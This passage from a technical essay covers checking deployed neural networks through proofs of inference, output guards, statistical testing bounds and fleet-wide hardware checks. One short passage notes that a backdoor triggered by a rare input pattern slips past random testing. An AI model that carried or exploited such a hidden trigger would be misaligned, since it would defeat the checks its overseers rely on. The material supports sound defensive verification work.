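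Another method needs less computation but gives less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all of the model's intermediate values and then reveals only those on a few random paths through the network. For the 7-billion-weight Llama model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds. Swapping the whole model would change values on almost every path, but a fault that changed one neuron would probably go undetected unless its effects spread to a path the user checked.

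All of these systems require the user to trust something. Sable's user needs an independent source for the fingerprint of the weights and for the model's tables and constants, since a provider who supplied them could choose a different function. She must also see every token of the prompt, including any instructions the provider added. FlashProve has a slow checking program, written in Lean and proved to accept only claims covered by the system's security theorem. Most users would run a faster C++ program, which agreed with the Lean program on every test proof but has not been proved to have the same property. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. Still, there is far less to examine in the checking program than in the GPU, the compiler and the numerical libraries.

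### Guarding the output

Sometimes a user only needs the output to stay within safe limits, even if the network computes it wrongly. A small program called an output guard, placed between the network and the rest of the system, can enforce those limits.

Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car in a crosswind depends on only one fact about the network, that its steering command c satisfies |c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25, where s₁ and s₀ are the last two sensor readings. An engineer can impose this condition with a guard that clamps c to the allowed range, instead of verifying it. If s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.5, c must lie between −2.75 and −0.25. The guard can use slightly narrower limits, −2.7 and −0.3, to leave room for its own rounding. It would then pass an output of −1.4 unchanged and replace an output of 10³⁷ from a defective chip with −0.3.

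The rest of the safety proof does not depend on how c was chosen. The proof now holds for any network, compiler and chip, as long as the assumptions about the wind, the sensor and the car's motion are true, the guard works correctly, and only the guard is connected to the steering.

Even a guard this simple can contain a mistake. A programmer might have it send −0.3 if c is above −0.3, −2.7 if c is below −2.7, and c otherwise. But faulty arithmetic can produce the special code for "not a number". Both comparisons are then false, so the guard would pass that code on to the steering. A safer guard lets c through only after confirming that it is at least −2.7 and at most −0.3. If c is "not a number", or the network doesn't answer in time, the guard can send the middle value, −1.5.

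An engineer can realistically verify a guard that consists of a few comparisons. She can compile it with CompCert and run it on a separate chip, so that a fault in the network's hardware doesn't disable the guard. If she writes it with integers, she might even be able to use the chain of proofs from CakeML to the Silver processor. In this example, the guard could steer the car without the network by always sending s₀ − 2s₁, so the network is useful only if it adds something else, such as a smoother ride.

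A guard works when it has the information to check an output and a safe alternative to use if the check fails. Both conditions hold for the rule that ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The guard can read the intruder's position and speed from the network's inputs and replace a forbidden answer with a suitable warning.

Many important properties do not meet these conditions. A guard can't check that an image shows a seven without recognising digits itself. It can limit a car's speed, but it can't keep the car away from a pedestrian whom the camera's network has failed to detect. It can't confirm robustness from one output, because robustness depends on the network's answers to many inputs. A network that reads medical scans has no safe default diagnosis, though the guard could refer doubtful cases to a doctor. A guard that stops a car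 whenever there is any doubt prevents collisions, but the car may not reach its destination. With a language model, a guard can block payments above a fixed limit but can't check whether a summary is accurate.

Methods that check execution can establish that a machine computed the stated function on the stated input, but they cannot show that the answer is right. A machine could supply a valid proof of inference for each of the digit classifier's 11 wrong answers, because it calculated the scores that the weights produce, and no one could successfully challenge those answers in TAO.

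## What can testing the deployed system establish?

Tests on labelled images exposed the digit classifier's 11 wrong answers. Such tests run the weights and the execution stack together, so an engineer can use them to estimate how often the whole system fails without having to prove anything about its parts.

Testing should estimate the failure rate under the conditions of use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines this rate as the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, so a mistake on a common input counts for more than a mistake on a rare one.

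### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and an engineer tests n inputs drawn independently from the same conditions. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If the deployed system fails each independent test with probability p, the probability that it passes all n tests is about 5% when np is 3. After n tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

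Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence means a run without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before testing.

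After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A service that handles a million inputs a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within this limit. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the engineer needs about 3 billion tests without a failure. Running them at one per second would take 95 years, and a person who needed a minute to judge each output would take 5,700 years.

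When some tests fail, the limit is higher. One failure raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For the digit classifier, with 11 failures in 360 tests, the limit is about 5%.

### Why tests can't show very low failure rates

Some uses need far lower failure rates than 10,000 tests can establish. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for systems on civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

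*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, about 114,000 years with ten copies, and about 114 years with 10,000. They can rarely test more than ten copies because these systems are expensive.

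Butler and Finelli then considered three ways around the problem. One is to test faster than real time. This could work for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, but a flight controller handles about ten inputs every second. Someone also has to decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the test.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and use the trend to predict the final failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in their own data. Bugs that often cause failures tend to show up first, so each later fix improves the program less.

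A third approach is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two neural networks may likewise misread the same badly written seven. Testing a highly reliable set of programs for independence is no easier than testing its reliability, because both require waiting for extremely rare failures.

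Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference, which starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates, called a prior, and revises them as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no useful beliefs and then sees t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only even odds that the system will run another thousand without one. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

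Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers could achieve the required reliability without knowing it until after a great deal of use. They suggest designing the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow an assumed failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

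### What earlier evidence can add

An engineer usually knows something about a system before she tests it, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior. When tests produce few or no failures, a prior chosen for convenience can largely determine the result. With conservative Bayesian inference, she only has to state part of a prior, for instance that she is 90% confident the failure rate is no higher than some goal. The method then considers every prior that fits her statement and uses the one that least supports the reliability claim she wants to make.

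Let θ be her confidence that the rate is at or below a goal g, and suppose she wants to show that it is at or below a less demanding limit p. If no test fails, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on the rate g and the rest on a rate just above p. After n tests, her confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars. They asked how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 92 million miles. They set the goal g at a rate 100 times lower than the human rate.

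| Belief before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| None, using the 3/n bound | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the cars meet the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the cars meet the goal | 476 million |

Good earlier evidence can reduce the testing by three-quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high confidence beforehand could make the testing feasible. But the 90% needs its own support, which Zhao and colleagues suggest getting by verifying a simple safety subsystem with conventional methods. Under these assumptions, no amount of testing can support a claim that the cars do better than the goal.

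Engineers can sometimes make a serious case that a small conventional program has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a learned model in real use, because its failures are too easy to find. Engineers can therefore justify a strong prior belief that a verified compiler or a simple output guard is free of faults, but not that the learned function is.

The records of failures also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose an assessor assumes only that the two failure rates add up to at least some tiny number, and the monitor then raises one false alarm. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor never raises false alarms, because its few failures are all missed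 dangers. The observed false alarm therefore rules out a good monitor, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes can restore it.

If the log had recorded only "one failure" and not its kind, the same assessor could have regained her confidence with more tests, so the vaguer record would have led to a more optimistic conclusion. She can avoid the collapse in confidence if she has evidence that even a good monitor produces both kinds of failure at some small rate. An engineer who logs wrong answers without noting whether the network or the machine caused them discards similar information.

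### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound needs no assumption about how the compiler or chip works, but it does make assumptions about the tests.

*Independent tests.* *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons why failures cluster. A stretch of bad weather may cause a car to make one mistake after another, or an error may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. Suppose an engineer tests a camera network on 10,000 video frames from 100 drives. If all the frames from a drive succeed or fail together, she has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%.

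Test inputs need to represent the conditions of use. If the tests left out a kind of input that makes up 1% of inputs in use, the failure rate could be as high as 1.03% after 10,000 successful tests. This is one reason Duede does not accept test accuracy alone as a justification. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe how conditions can change after testing, as when mutations of the COVID-19 virus made its early symptoms less useful for prediction. A network may also have learned to rely on notes in the margins of medical images, and another hospital may not add such notes.

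Grote and colleagues add that developers can use a test set only once if they want the usual guarantee. If they choose between networks by their test results, the chosen network's score will tend to overstate its reliability, even if each network is tested on fresh inputs. Suppose a developer tries 20 networks that each fail on 0.03% of inputs, and runs 10,000 tests on each. Each network has a 5% chance of passing every test, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

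The limit of 3/n assumes that every output is judged correctly. If the person or program judging the outputs notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Some outputs are hard to judge even in principle. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the assessor has to work out whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers reconstruct such cases by simulation, but their own method assumes that the resulting labels are right. A language model's summary is also hard to judge, because two careful readers may disagree about whether it is accurate.

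Checking only the compiler and hardware is easier, because the engineer can compare the deployed network's scores with those from a slow but trusted calculation. She can automate millions of these comparisons, but they can miss a fault in any library or preprocessing step that both calculations use.

*An unchanged configuration.* The compiler bug that Anthropic's evaluations missed appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. Suppose 5% of requests arrive in large batches. An engineer who tests only small batches learns nothing about those requests. If she instead runs 10,000 tests with the same mix of batch sizes as in real use, about 500 will involve large batches. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.03% overall, but it is 0.6% for large batches.

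After a change of compiler or chip, tests of the old version still provide evidence about the new one if there is reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version of a car would need after the old one had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse would need no further testing. At 99% confidence she would need about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief about the safety goal applied only to the old version. An engineer who replaces a compiler could use the same calculation, but would need evidence to justify her confidence that the new version is no worse.

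The bound applies to inputs that arrive by chance, not to inputs chosen by an adversary. If a backdoor responds to a pattern that occurs in one in a million ordinary images, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the pattern can trigger the failure every time.

### One faulty machine in a thousand

The bound also assumes that the tested machine behaves like the machines in use. Tests on one machine can reveal a miscompilation or design flaw that all of them share, but not a manufacturing defect in another machine.

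Take a rate of one faulty machine in 1,000, which is close to the reported rate for silent faults. The chance that a random sample of ten machines contains no faulty one is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990.

If one machine in a thousand is faulty, a test on ten randomly chosen machines will miss the fault at least 99% of the time, even if the engineer runs a billion inputs on each. She would need to test about 3,000 machines to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one. If all ten machines are sound, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the fleet is faulty.

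Testing every machine is more practical. If a faulty machine changes one answer in 100, comparing 300 of its answers with trusted results will expose it 95% of the time. A fleet of 1,000 machines would need 300,000 automatic comparisons. The engineer should run them at full load and at normal operating temperatures to expose defects that depend on load or heat. Rarer errors need more comparisons, since 300 would almost certainly miss a fault that changes only one answer in a million.

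### Combining a test with a proof

Testing measures the deployed model's average behaviour over the inputs in use, whereas a robustness certificate covers every input in its region, however rare, if the machine meets the certificate's assumptions. Testing can't replace the certificate because there are too many possible inputs to test. Even if each of the 64 pixels in a digit image could take only three values, the image would have more than 10³⁰ versions.

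Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to combine the two, which is to count every violation of an assumption as a failure. For a certified network, this gives

P(failure) ≤ P(the certificate does not cover the input) + P(the machine breaks the certificate's assumptions).

Imagine a more robust digit classifier in a mail-sorting machine, where dust and poor lighting change each pixel by up to 0.02. An engineer wants to know how often these changes, or an error by the machine, would alter the answer. She collects two kinds of evidence:

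- *The network.* She draws 30,000 clean images from the conditions of use. For every one of them, a verifier proves that the leading digit keeps a lead of at least 0.01 after any change of up to 0.02 per pixel. With 95% confidence, fewer than one image in 10,000 lacks such a certificate.
- *The machine.* She runs 3 million dusty or badly lit images on the deployed machine and compares the scores with an exact calculation. The lead never differs by as much as 0.01. With 95% confidence, this happens for fewer than one image in a million.

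If an image has a certificate and the machine's error in the lead is below 0.01, the answer can't change. The probability that it does change is therefore at most

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101,

or about one in 9,900. Nobody had to label any images, because the verifier and the exact calculation did all the checking.

This figure applies to the machine she tested. If the post office sends each image to a random machine in a large fleet, she also has to allow for defective machines. If one machine in 1,000 is defective, and she counts every answer from a defective machine as a failure, she has to add 0.001. The total rises to 0.001101, or about one in 900, and most of it comes from machines she hasn't tested. She could reduce the added 0.001 by testing every machine or by finding evidence that defective machines rarely change an answer.

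The engineer can add these probabilities even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one failure occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Multiplying probabilities, as in the calculation for three voting programs, does require independence. Every term in the sum must be a probability per image processed in normal use, so the engineer must convert a rate per chip or per hour before adding it.

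The terms must also cover every way the system can fail. Neither term includes a preprocessing mistake that the trusted calculation shares with the deployed program. The verifier could also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think it would be hard to put a probability on an error in a proof, so it is better for the engineer to have an independent checker confirm the certificates than to guess that probability.

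Her confidence in the sum is lower than in either limit. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so she can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident overall, she can require 97.5% for each. This changes the bound from 3/n to about 3.7/n, so she needs roughly 37,000 certified images and 3.7 million comparisons. The estimate for defective machines comes from field reports and has its own uncertainty.

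The sum also leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes. To include them, the engineer has to add an error rate measured on labelled images. For the original digit classifier, that rate could be as high as 5%, about 50 times the allowance for defective machines.

An attacker would affect the two terms differently. The certificates cover every change of up to 0.02 per pixel, including changes that an attacker selects. The 3 million comparisons cover only changes caused by dust and lighting, so they put no limit on the errors that someone could cause by studying the machine and searching for inputs on which it miscalculates. To guard against such an attacker, the engineer needs a proven bound on the machine's error for every input and evidence that the compiler and chip meet the proof's assumptions.
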